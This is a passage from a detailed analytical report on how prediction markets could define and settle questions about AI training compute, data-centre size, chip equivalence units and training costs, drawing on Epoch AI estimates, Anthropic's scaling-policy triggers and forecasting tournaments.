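The 3× and 60× estimates differ by a factor of 400 after two years, while a "Confident" estimate of raw compute is usually within a factor of three. The outcome of a market on effective compute would depend much more on whose rate the rules adopted than on what the developer did.

### Why the rate is so hard to settle

A single rate may not exist. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. Developers switched from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and they improved the balance between model size and training text. Both changes help more as training runs grow. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times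 as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a total gain of more than 20,000×, though the experiments stopped at 10^18. If this is right, the efficiency gain depends on the size of the run as well as the year, and a market's rules would have to specify both.

Estimates based on only a few models can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month for a year would multiply to 5^12, or about 244 million. Epoch AI's newsletter on the subject gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 2× and 50×, and notes that this guess might change from day to day.

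*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* lists gains for individual scores that range from about 2× to 30,000× a year. In the comments, a critic argued that this spread showed the method was unreliable, and the post's author offered to bet on his own expectation of about 20× a year. The critic declined because making and settling a bet takes so much time that only stakes of six or seven figures would make it worthwhile.

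DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. The critic predicted that a year later, the least compute used to train a model that scored at least 65 would be around 3 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80% chance that it would be between 6 × 10^22 and 10^24. This would be about a 13-fold reduction in a year, and the post's author replied that he also considered it quite likely. Much of their disagreement disappeared once they had to name a model, a score and a date. A market could use the same wording, but it would also have to specify the September 2025 version of the index, and it would still need an Epoch AI compute estimate for the model that used the least compute.

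### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

Anthropic has used effective compute to decide when to test its models for dangerous capabilities. Under the 2024 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would routinely check whether six months had passed, or effective compute had risen more than fourfold, since its last comprehensive assessment, and if so, carry out another. The forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* called "routinely" too vague and argued that Anthropic should commit to an assessment at least every six months. The fourfold trigger remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

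A fourfold rise means an improvement equal to what four times the training compute would have produced with unchanged methods. If Anthropic had kept its raw compute constant, it would have taken 15 months to reach the trigger with a gain of 3× a year, and four months with a gain of 60× a year. This difference matters less inside a company than on a market. Anthropic can train small models with old and new methods and compare them, and the six-month limit restricts how long a bad estimate can delay a test. It also doesn't have to convince anyone who has bet on the answer.

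Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, seems to have dropped the numerical trigger and relies on published Risk Reports. According to an outside summary, *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, Anthropic must publish a discussion of the risks if a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in the previous report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, still has sections on the reports and their external review.

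"Significantly more capable" is a sensible test for a company but a poor one for a market, because Anthropic decides whether it is met. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the reports but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account. According to Anthropic, a trust that helps oversee the company has been able to request external reviews since April 2026. An outside reviewer's published verdict would be easier to bet on than the company's decision to write a discussion.

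### The case for adjusting anyway

People often bet on training compute because they want to know how capable AI will be, but raw FLOP is becoming a worse guide to capability. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Models still became far more capable over that period. Someone who correctly predicted that GPT-5 would use less compute than GPT-4.5 could have wrongly concluded that it would be weaker.

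Ho and colleagues give GPT-4.5 a capability score of 2.09 and GPT-5 a score of 2.65. Using their average value of *k*, a developer would have needed e^(0.56 ÷ 0.168), or 28, times GPT-4.5's training compute to get GPT-5's score with GPT-4.5's methods. So effective compute rose sharply while raw compute probably fell, which fits most users' experience much better. But the multiplier is 16 with Llama 2's *k* and over 100 with Llama 3.1's. Some of the improvement also comes from the extra computation GPT-5 does while answering, which is not part of training.

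This calculation doesn't use either model's training compute. In the equation, effective compute is the capability score on a different scale, and the conversion adds the uncertainty in *k* without adding information. A question writer who cares about capability would do better to ask about the score itself. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a market could name that index and the date to read it. Raw FLOP is still the right measure for questions about hardware, energy use or legal thresholds.

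### What the developer's staff know

Some OpenAI employees know how much compute went into GPT-5. They have little to gain from using that knowledge on a play-money market, but it would give them an obvious advantage on a real-money one. OpenAI fired an employee who had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to an internal message quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not disclose which trades the employee made.

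Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) reports that the analytics firm Unusual Whales found 77 suspicious positions in 60 Polymarket accounts around OpenAI events, including the launch of GPT-5. In the hours before OpenAI announced its web browser, 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000. These patterns suggest inside knowledge but do not prove it, because some traders may have followed rumours or copied one another.

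American prosecutors have since brought a case over trades that resemble betting on secret training compute. In May 2026, they charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer, with using unpublished figures on the year's most searched people to trade on Polymarket. Mondaq's *DOJ And CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases In Prediction Markets* reports that he allegedly risked $2.7 million and made $1.2 million. The charges include fraud under commodity trading law, on the theory that he misused information obtained through a position of trust.

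A developer's compute figure is also confidential and commercially valuable, so the same theory could apply. But National Law Review's *Keeping Tabs* notes that courts have not yet decided whether breaking a confidentiality policy is enough for liability. Spagnuolo also lived in Switzerland and traded on a market outside the American regulatory system. His lawyers have asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

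Someone who only wants to read the price may welcome such trading, because it moves the price closer to the truth. Prediction markets have courted insiders for this reason, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. But the people on the other side of the trades lose money, and they may stop trading if they expect to lose to insiders. In its Federal Register notice, the CFTC asked whether trading by better-informed people serves the public, and whether the answer depends on the type of event. It also asked how to treat events that one person or a small group controls.

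Training compute falls into that category because the developer decides whether and when to publish a figure and what to include in it. Under Besiroglu's rules, as under RAND's, a developer's figure for pre-training alone could replace a higher estimate that covers every stage. An employee who knew such an announcement was coming could profit without knowing the total. A real-money contract could reduce this risk by accepting a developer's figure only if it covers every stage in the contract's definition. It could also cancel trades made shortly before the announcement, though this would miss employees who traded earlier.

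## Questions on the largest cluster, and comparing chips of different generations

Questions about hardware have a better chance of settling than questions about training runs. OpenAI can keep the size of GPT-5's training run secret, but it is hard to hide a building that draws as much power as San Diego. Outsiders can count its cooling fans in satellite photographs and read the permits for its generators. Hardware questions still need a unit that works for several generations of chips, and a rule for which chips belong to one cluster (a group of chips networked together to work on the same job).

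### Metaculus's count of GPUs

Metaculus' *How large will the largest cluster used to train an AI model* (2023) asked for the size of the largest cluster, in "GPUs", at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025. For 2023, the median forecast was 27,900 and the middle half ran from 23,650 to 33,550. Metaculus resolved the 2023 question at 50,900. A summary of the question shown beside Barnett's *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* (2020) gives 50,940 for 2023, 200,000 for 2024 and more than 300,000 for 2025. The 2025 figure was still a forecast, and 300,000 was the top of the range forecasters could choose from.

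The 2023 result probably refers to Google's demonstration, announced that November, of a training job on 50,944 TPU v5e chips. TPUs (tensor processing units) are AI chips that Google designs, and they are not strictly GPUs. By Google's specifications, a TPU v5e has about a fifth of the 8-bit speed of an H100, so the cluster matched roughly 10,000 H100s. A cluster of 15,000 H100s would have been more powerful but would have ranked far below it by chip count.

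If Metaculus was counting Colossus 1, the data centre that xAI (now SpaceXAI) built in Memphis, its 2024 result included an expansion that came seven weeks too late by Epoch AI's dating. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at 100,000 H100-equivalents from September 2024 and at 200,000 from 17 February 2025. Epoch AI allows for an error of three months in such dates, so Metaculus may still have been right.

Even a count of Nvidia's chips can be off by a factor of two. A GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, and a GB200 NVL72 server contains 72. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, industry sources usually mean 50,000 B200s when they mention "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips", although a literal reader might count 100,000.

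### A trillion dollars, less depreciation

Manifold's *$1T AI training cluster before 2031?* measures the cluster in dollars. It tests a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the largest training clusters will cost over $1 trillion around 2030. The market was trading at 65%. The total covers computers, buildings, cooling and networking, but not power plants. The market's creator uses nominal dollars and subtracts "reasonable depreciation", so obsolete chips that originally cost a trillion dollars would not count.

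The rules don't specify a depreciation schedule, and the choice could decide the outcome. Suppose a company has a $1.3 trillion cluster with an average age of 18 months. Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of a data centre's capital cost to servers and networking, which comes to $890 billion here. If this equipment loses its value evenly over six years, the cluster is worth $1.08 trillion. With a three-year schedule, the cluster is worth $855 billion. Both figures ignore depreciation of the buildings, which is much slower.

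The computers must be "networked together and training one model". In a training run, all the chips usually combine their results after each step and continue from the same parameters. The rules don't require this, so distant sites that exchange updates only occasionally can count as one cluster. One trader expected this to make the question hard to resolve. Another asked whether Google would qualify if it had spent $1 trillion on all its TPUs and trained across them. Under the rules it would, if all of those chips were training one model at the time. Outsiders could estimate the value of the sites, but they could hardly check what the chips were doing.

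At Epoch AI's average of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing hardware, $1 trillion buys 26 gigawatts. The largest planned site listed in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, which should reach 2.3 gigawatts in 2028 and would cost about $86 billion. Even Manifold's *$100B AI training cluster before 2029?*, which has the same depreciation clause and stood at 82%, would need a larger site, or several sites that count as one, to resolve YES.

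Training a model across several sites is technically possible. In 2025, Epoch AI described how a 10-gigawatt run could use a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expected developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. So far, developers have linked distant sites only for runs much smaller than the largest.

### Estimating a data centre from the air

Epoch AI finds data centres through company announcements, news reports and satellite images, then looks for local permits. Diesel generators pollute the air, so operators usually need an air-quality permit, which lists the number and power of the generators they will install. Backup power often matches the site's peak demand, although some of the largest sites have much less.

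The satellite images show how much heat the site can remove. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and modern AI data centres put large cooling units on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI estimates each unit's capacity from its type, size and number of fans, using specifications for hundreds of products. At Google's site in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated their capacity at 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit converts to almost the same figure.

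Dividing the cooling capacity by an allowance for other sources of heat gives the IT power, the power available to the computing hardware. If Epoch AI doesn't know which chips are inside, it guesses from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. It then calculates:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead)

The overhead covers the rest of the server and the network. Epoch AI uses an overhead factor of 1.74 for many chips, based on an Nvidia server. With that factor, 100 megawatts supports about 82,000 H100s at 700 watts each, or 57,000 B200s at 1,000 watts each. The B200s have the speed of about 131,000 H100s, so assuming B200s when the chips are H100s would make the estimate about 60% too high.

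Epoch AI says that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the cooling system can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI initially estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a building at Fairwater Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Estimates for other sites can be checked against several sources. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

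### The largest by power and by compute

These are the five largest sites in the latest ranking by Epoch AI:

| Data centre | Owner | IT power, megawatts | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

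Colossus 2 ranks first by both power and compute, while New Carlisle ranks second by power and third by compute. New Carlisle supports 789 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 1,237 in Abilene, because Amazon uses its own Trainium chips there.

The two measures also recently put different data centres first. Epoch AI's power ranking of 6 November 2026 put New Carlisle ahead of Colossus 2, by 1,037 megawatts to 946. The same day, Epoch AI published a report on a Huawei site. The report called Colossus 2 the world's largest AI data centre, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, but it was comparing computing capacity. A market on "the largest AI data centre according to Epoch AI" could have resolved either way.

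Estimation error also matters when sites are close in size. For record-holding sites, Epoch AI expects 80% of its compute estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value. If errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is a 90% chance that Colossus 2 has more compute than Abilene, but only a 69% chance that it has more power than New Carlisle. Both chances are probably somewhat higher, because SpaceXAI has disclosed chip counts for Colossus 2.

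The record for compute changed hands six times between June 2025 and May 2026. In February 2026, Prometheus overtook New Carlisle with 490,000 H100-equivalents to New Carlisle's 470,000, a margin far smaller than the error in these estimates. Planned capacity is even less certain. The data behind Epoch AI's chart of record holders projected just over a million H100-equivalents for Prometheus by October 2026, about 30% more than the figure in the latest ranking.

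The same data include an entry called "TEST for cooling quantities", which duplicates the figures for Google's Omaha site. The duplicate does not affect the record, but a contract on the number of large sites could count Omaha twice. A market on the world total should not use this database either, since Epoch AI estimates that it covers 46% of global capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

### Converting a mixed fleet

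Suppose a company owns 50,000 A100s, 100,000 H100s and 20,000 B200s, three successive generations of Nvidia chips. The number of H100-equivalents is:

Σ (number of chips × performance of the chip ÷ performance of an H100)

The table uses Nvidia's datasheet figures for the chip versions mounted on dedicated server boards. Memory bandwidth is how much data a chip can read from its memory per second.

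| Measure | A100 | H100 | B200 | Fleet in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense BF16 speed, teraFLOP/s | 312 | 989 | 2,250 | 161,000 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 2.04 | 3.35 | 8.0 | 178,000 |
| Fastest floating-point format, teraFLOP/s | 312 (BF16) | 1,979 (FP8) | 9,000 (FP4) | 199,000 |
| Chip power, watts | 400 | 700 | 1,000 | 157,000 |

For dense BF16 speed, the sum is:

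50,000 × 312/989 + 100,000 + 20,000 × 2,250/989 ≈ 161,000

The total is higher when measured by memory bandwidth, mainly because an A100 has 61% of an H100's bandwidth but only 32% of its arithmetic speed. The A100s therefore count as 30,000 H100s by bandwidth and 16,000 by arithmetic speed. Bandwidth matters most when a trained model is generating text, because the chip must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory.

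The highest total rates the A100 on 16-bit arithmetic, the H100 on 8-bit and the B200 on 4-bit. The B200s count as 91,000 H100s, twice as many as in BF16, because the B200 has a 4-bit format that the H100 lacks. The comparison is fair only if the company can do the same work with 4-bit numbers.

Epoch AI divides each chip's dense 8-bit speed by the H100's 1,979 teraFLOP/s. According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI accepts floating-point or integer operations, and uses 16-bit speed for chips with no 8-bit format. The fleet again comes to 161,000, because all three chips run twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16. But the A100 supports only integers in 8 bits, so if a contract specified "FP8, or BF16 where FP8 is unavailable", the A100s would count for half as much and the total would fall to 153,000.

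The choice of B200 version also matters a little. The one in the GB200 NVL72 is faster, equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, which would bring the fleet to 166,000 H100 equivalents.

### When sparse figures double the count

Nvidia's advertised "sparse" speeds, which depend on skipping zeros, are double the dense ones. Using sparse speeds for every chip doubles the fleet's total in FLOP/s but leaves the number of H100-equivalents unchanged, because the doubling cancels out. Mixing sparse and dense speeds makes the conversion wrong. For example, dividing the B200's sparse BF16 speed of 4,500 teraFLOP/s by the H100's dense 989 counts the B200s as 91,000 H100s and brings the fleet to 207,000 H100-equivalents.

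This could affect how a question listed by Metaculus (2024) resolves. The question is when a Chinese organisation will train a large model on GPUs that deliver more than "1500 TFLOPs@FP16", and its title doesn't specify dense or sparse. DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on H800s, would meet the speed requirement on the chip's sparse figure of 1,979 teraFLOP/s but not on its dense figure of 989.

Google publishes dense speeds for its TPUs, so dividing them by the H100's sparse speed would halve the estimate of Google's fleet. With the H100's dense speed as the divisor, a TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100s, close to the B200's count. If each chip were rated at its fastest format, the B200 would count for almost twice as much as the TPU, whose fastest listed format is FP8. Counting TPUs without converting them hides improvements between generations. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies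 the chips to Google, shipped about 65% more TPUs than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled.

### China's holdings

H100-equivalents are most useful for adding up many kinds of chip, as in estimates of China's computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, without giving an interval. The estimate excludes smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad.

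Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggled chips at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two estimates. One starts from indictments and press reports of diverted chips and adjusts for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles. The median would be roughly a third of China's total, which implies that the total is about 2 million H100-equivalents.

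ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit and estimates 2.8 million, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About a million of that comes from chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Without them, the estimate is 1.8 million, close to the total that Epoch AI's work implies.

| What counts as China's compute | Share of the world total |
|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own, excluding smuggled ones | Just over 5% |
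| The same, with smuggled chips | About 8% |
| Chips that ChinaTalk counts, including smuggled and rented ones | About 14% |

A third approach uses customs records to work out where chips end up. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in China, including chips made there.

The total also depends on whether chips are compared by arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export limits on arithmetic speed. Each has only 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, so together they count as 224,000 H100s. But the H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100, and *The H20 Problem*, by the American think tank IFP, calls it 20% faster for inference. Measured by bandwidth, the same chips would count as about 1.8 million H100s, nearly as many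 as China's entire stock under the usual measure.

### Total processing performance, MLPerf and megawatts

American export rules use total processing performance, which is a chip's dense speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the format. An H100 scores about 15,800 in either FP8 (1,979 × 8) or BF16 (989 × 16). A B200 scores 36,000 in either FP8 or FP4, and an A100 scores 4,992, so the fleet again comes to 161,000 H100-equivalents.

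A new format with half as many bits therefore doesn't raise the score if it only doubles the speed. But if a chip ran three times as fast in 4 bits as in 8, its score would rise by half, because the rules take the highest result. The fastest-format measure is much more sensitive to new formats. IFP estimated that without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI compute as China from chips made in 2026, depending on whether Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, are measured in FP4 or FP8.

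Total processing performance ignores memory and networking, and chip makers can design around limits based on it. The first US export limits applied only to chips that exceeded thresholds for both arithmetic and network speed, so Nvidia could comply by slowing only the H800's connections. When the US tightened the limits on arithmetic, Nvidia responded with the H20.

MLPerf Training, a set of tests run by the industry group MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set standard. The result depends on memory, networking and software as well as arithmetic speed. In a 2024 round, Nvidia reported that a B200 was about twice as fast as an H100 on a test based on GPT-3. At that ratio, the B200s in the fleet would count as 40,000 H100s, compared with 45,000 if they were converted by BF16 speed.

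MLPerf is a good check on datasheet speeds but a poor basis for a contract lasting several years. Companies choose which systems to submit, and better software can change the results without any change to the hardware. MLCommons also replaces old tests, including the one based on GPT-3. If nobody runs A100s on the new test, there is no way to convert them.

Measuring a cluster in megawatts avoids the question of numerical formats, and observers can estimate its power from outside the building. Converting the example fleet by chip power gives 157,000 H100-equivalents, which is close to 161,000 only because the measure overcounts the A100s and undercounts the B200s by similar amounts.

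Power becomes a worse guide to computing capacity as chips improve. From the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, the power capacity of OpenAI's fleet grew 9.5-fold, from about 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the fleet's computing capacity grew 16.5-fold, from 103,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If a company replaced its chips with faster ones that used the same power, a market that measured compute in megawatts would show no change.

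The contract must also specify whether it measures power as IT capacity, total facility capacity or average consumption. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power but 20.4 gigawatts of total facility power, which includes cooling. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity.

For training hardware, dense 8-bit speed is the best of these units, as long as the contract fixes the conversion for each chip. A question about running finished models should give more weight to memory. Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index for this purpose in November 2026 and found that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

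### What "one cluster" and "operational" should mean

Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they are near each other, usually less than 10 kilometres apart, and share a hardware owner or operator. The buildings need not be networked together, and several customers may use them for different jobs, so the largest data centre may not be the largest training cluster. A question about the largest training cluster must specify that the chips worked on one model at the same time, which usually only the developer can confirm. If a contract needs to settle without the developer's disclosure, it should be based on the largest data centre instead.

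"Operational" should mean that the owner has installed the chips and the site can power them. Chips can take weeks or months to go from delivery to use, so sales figures overstate working capacity. The date matters because the largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months. At that rate, a three-month error in the date changes the capacity figure by about 35%, slightly more than the factor of 1.3 that Epoch AI allows for error in compute itself.

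For a market that settles on Epoch AI's database, the rules could say:

*The contract settles on the highest operational capacity of any single data centre in the database at noon UTC on 31 January 2028, in H100-equivalents. The database decides which buildings belong to one data centre. Capacity counts only if the owner has installed the chips and the site can power them. Each chip counts as its dense 8-bit speed divided by 1,979 teraFLOP/s, using the conversion table attached to this contract. Planned capacity, test entries and later revisions do not count.*

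The table should list every chip already on sale and give the rule for adding new ones. If Epoch AI changes its own conversion before settlement, the operator can still apply the old one, as long as the database still lists the number and type of chips at each site.

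## Forecasts of what the largest training run costs

Dollars are a common unit for training runs on different chips, such as A100s and B200s, but few developers publish what a run cost them. An outsider who estimates the cost has to decide what the chips were worth, how long they will last and whose salaries to include. Two published estimates of the cost of Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, differ by a factor of six.

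### What forecasters expected in 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Eighty were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 were experts on existential risk or on particular threats such as AI and nuclear war. Question 46 was about how much a developer would spend on compute in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Unreleased models counted, and a panel of experts would decide the answer if no authoritative source had one.

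Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives the superforecasters' median for the cost of the largest training run in 2024 as $35 million. Their typical 90% range ran from $10 million to $70 million. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives the experts' median as $60 million, but fewer than 20 experts answered, and at most seven of them specialised in AI. For 2030, the organisers classed anything below $110 million as a low forecast. The superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending would double every 8.4 years, rising from $35 million in 2024 to about $300 million in 2050.

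Spending passed that level about 25 years early. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, from July 2025, is close to $500 million.

Most teams started from the cost of recent runs, which they put at about $10 million, and multiplied it by a modest factor. They argued that technology companies were cutting costs and that developers were running out of training text. One team expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than Chinchilla, which DeepMind had described that spring. The teams also had little reason to trust OpenAI's old trend, which had broken down after GPT-3. The experts began with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters, then lowered them after discussion.

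The teams did not know that OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the tournament closed. Hadshar cites a later estimate that the training cost $50 million, so the superforecasters' figure for the end of 2024 was probably already too low when they submitted it. They could have allowed for secret runs by using a 2020 report on when AI might transform the economy, in which Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy guessed that the largest unreleased run was two to eight times the size of the largest published one. Multiplying the teams' $10 million by that range gives $20–80 million, which includes the later estimate for GPT-4. Cotra's forecast for 2025 was $1 billion, about twice the estimate for Grok 4.

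The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 XPT questions with known outcomes, but its summary gives no result for the spending question. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while experts in the field gave them 24.6%. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple extrapolation of the current trend.

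### Three ways to price the same run

*Amortised cost* charges a training run for the part of the chips' life that it uses up. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) multiplies the chip-hours by the depreciated cost of the hardware, adds 23% for the network that connects the cluster, and then adds electricity. With depreciation in equal steps, the formula is:

cost = chip-hours × (price per chip × 1.23 ÷ useful life in hours) + electricity

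Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, including post-training. Suppose each H800 cost $30,000, including its share of the server, and lasts four years, or about 35,000 hours. The hardware then costs $1.05 per chip-hour, or $2.9 million for the run. Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour adds at most $0.3 million, for a total of $3.2 million. If the chips last only two years, the total is $6.2 million.

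*Cloud rental cost* is simpler. It is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the market price of renting a chip for an hour. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run cost $5.6 million. According to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, this method probably overestimates what leading developers pay, because most own their chips or have private rental agreements.

*Full development cost* includes the staff and all the compute used to develop the model, including experiments and failed runs. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* attributes 29–49% of this cost to research staff, 47–64% to computing hardware and 2–6% to energy for the models it analysed this way. The staff share falls to 19–33% without equity, the company shares that employees receive as part of their pay. If equity is included, a model's cost can rise because investors have raised the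 value of its developer.

The table compares two models from 2023. The amortised figures come from the same paper, and the rental figures come from Stanford University's AI Index. The last row is only an illustration, which assumes that experiments and failed runs used as much compute as the final run and that staff costs, including equity, made up 29–49% of the total.

| Measure | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra |
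|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and energy, final run | $40 million | $30 million |
| Cloud rental price, final run | $79 million | $192 million |
| Full development, illustrative | $113–157 million | $85–118 million |

GPT-4 was more expensive to train than Gemini Ultra by amortised cost, but at rental prices Gemini Ultra cost more than twice as much as GPT-4. A market on the most expensive run of 2023 could therefore have resolved to either model, depending on the measure. The rankings differ partly because Google designs its own chips. For some models trained on TPUs, the amortised figures are based on an estimate of what the chips cost to produce, while the rental price includes Google's profit.

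### The 178 million dollar result

Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* (2023) is a group of questions that opened in June 2023 and closes at the end of 2030. The first question resolved at $178 million. The median of the 17 forecasts was $127.7 million, and the middle half ranged from $60 million to $214 million.

Metaculus does not name a model, a source or a cost measure beside the result. The result almost certainly refers to 2023, because Metaculus was already showing it in December 2024, before that year was over. The closest figure in the table is the rental price of Gemini Ultra, which is 8% higher than the result, and none of the amortised estimates is close.

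If Metaculus had used amortised cost, the result would have been about $40 million, below the forecasters' lower quartile. Their median, which was 28% too low, would have been three times too high. The choice of measure also matters for the superforecasters' $35 million, which is only slightly below GPT-4's amortised cost but a fifth of the figure Metaculus accepted. Both of those comparison figures are for a year earlier than the forecast date.

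For the three later dates in the group, the medians in one copy of the page were $379 million, $873 million and about $1 billion. The forecasting scale appears to end at $1 billion. Forecasters can put probability above that point, but they can't distinguish $1.1 billion from $10 billion, so the last median may reflect the scale's upper limit more than their expectations.

### When a run will cost a billion dollars

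Epoch AI estimates that the amortised cost of the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and expected the largest to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts the record cost in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds slower growth since GPT-4, with a roughly tenfold rise, or about a doubling each year. Growth of 2.4 times a year would have produced a more than eighteenfold rise over the same period. However, the database has no training compute figures for the leading closed models of 2026, so the chart may miss a higher record.

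Secret runs have distorted these trends before. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* used Google's Minerva, at $3.27 million, as the most expensive known run and found that costs were tripling every year. At that rate, a run would cost $233 billion by 2032, or about 1% of America's 2021 GDP. GPT-4, then still secret, finished training within months of Minerva's release and cost about twelve times as much.

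Manifold's *Will any frontier-class model training run be announced with >$1B total compute* has a deadline of 31 December 2026. The price was 55%, but apparently nobody had traded, so this was probably the creator's starting figure. The creator does not trade and fixed the wording in advance. The run must be for a single model, which excludes the total cost of a research programme. Three kinds of evidence count:

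- a statement by the developer, for example in a technical report or an earnings call
- a calculation by Epoch AI from a disclosed FLOP count and market prices for GPU-hours
- a credible estimate in an academic paper, including one without peer review

Using market prices for GPU-hours suggests the rental measure, but the rules do not specify a price. At 40% utilisation and the H100's 16-bit speed, Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take 350 million GPU-hours. That comes to $700 million at $2 an hour and $1.05 billion at $3. The rules also set no earliest date for the run, so a new calculation for a 2025 model could resolve the market as Yes. The strongest objection would be that Grok 4's FLOP count is an outside estimate, not a "disclosed" one.

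The other ways to resolve the market are less strict. Manifold accepts published claims about the cost of training a model "at face value" if the source is credible. If a chief executive says that a model cost a billion dollars to train, the market can resolve Yes even if that figure includes salaries and failed experiments.

### How much computation a dollar buys

Forecasts of spending say little about the size of a training run unless we also know price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys. Question 47 of the XPT was about the lowest price, in 2021 dollars, of one gigaFLOP/s (10^9 FLOP/s) on a widely used processor. Turning a chip's price into operations per dollar requires assumptions about how long and how fully someone uses it:

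operations per dollar = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × useful life in seconds ÷ price

Hadshar converts the superforecasters' median for 2024 to 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Cotra's forecast for 2025 was 3.8 × 10^18, more than five times as much. Much of the gap exists because the XPT specified the retail price at a chip's release, while Cotra assumed that large buyers pay a third to half of that price. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of price-performance was above the superforecasters' 90% range. Some forecasters had used outdated prices and unknowingly predicted that computation would be more expensive in 2024 than it was in 2022.

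Multiplying the superforecasters' two medians for 2024 gives a largest training run of about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is close to the estimate for GPT-4, so the two forecasts together implied almost no growth in two years.

The superforecasters also expected slow progress in the long run. Their medians imply that the price of computation halves every 4.1 years, while Cotra assumed 2.5 years. By 2050, a dollar would buy 80 times as much computation at the superforecasters' rate and 1,350 times as much at Cotra's. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), whose trend Epoch AI used for its early cost estimates, found that GPU speed per dollar had doubled about every two and a half years.

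The measured trend depends on numerical precision. The table uses illustrative prices for three generations of Nvidia chips.

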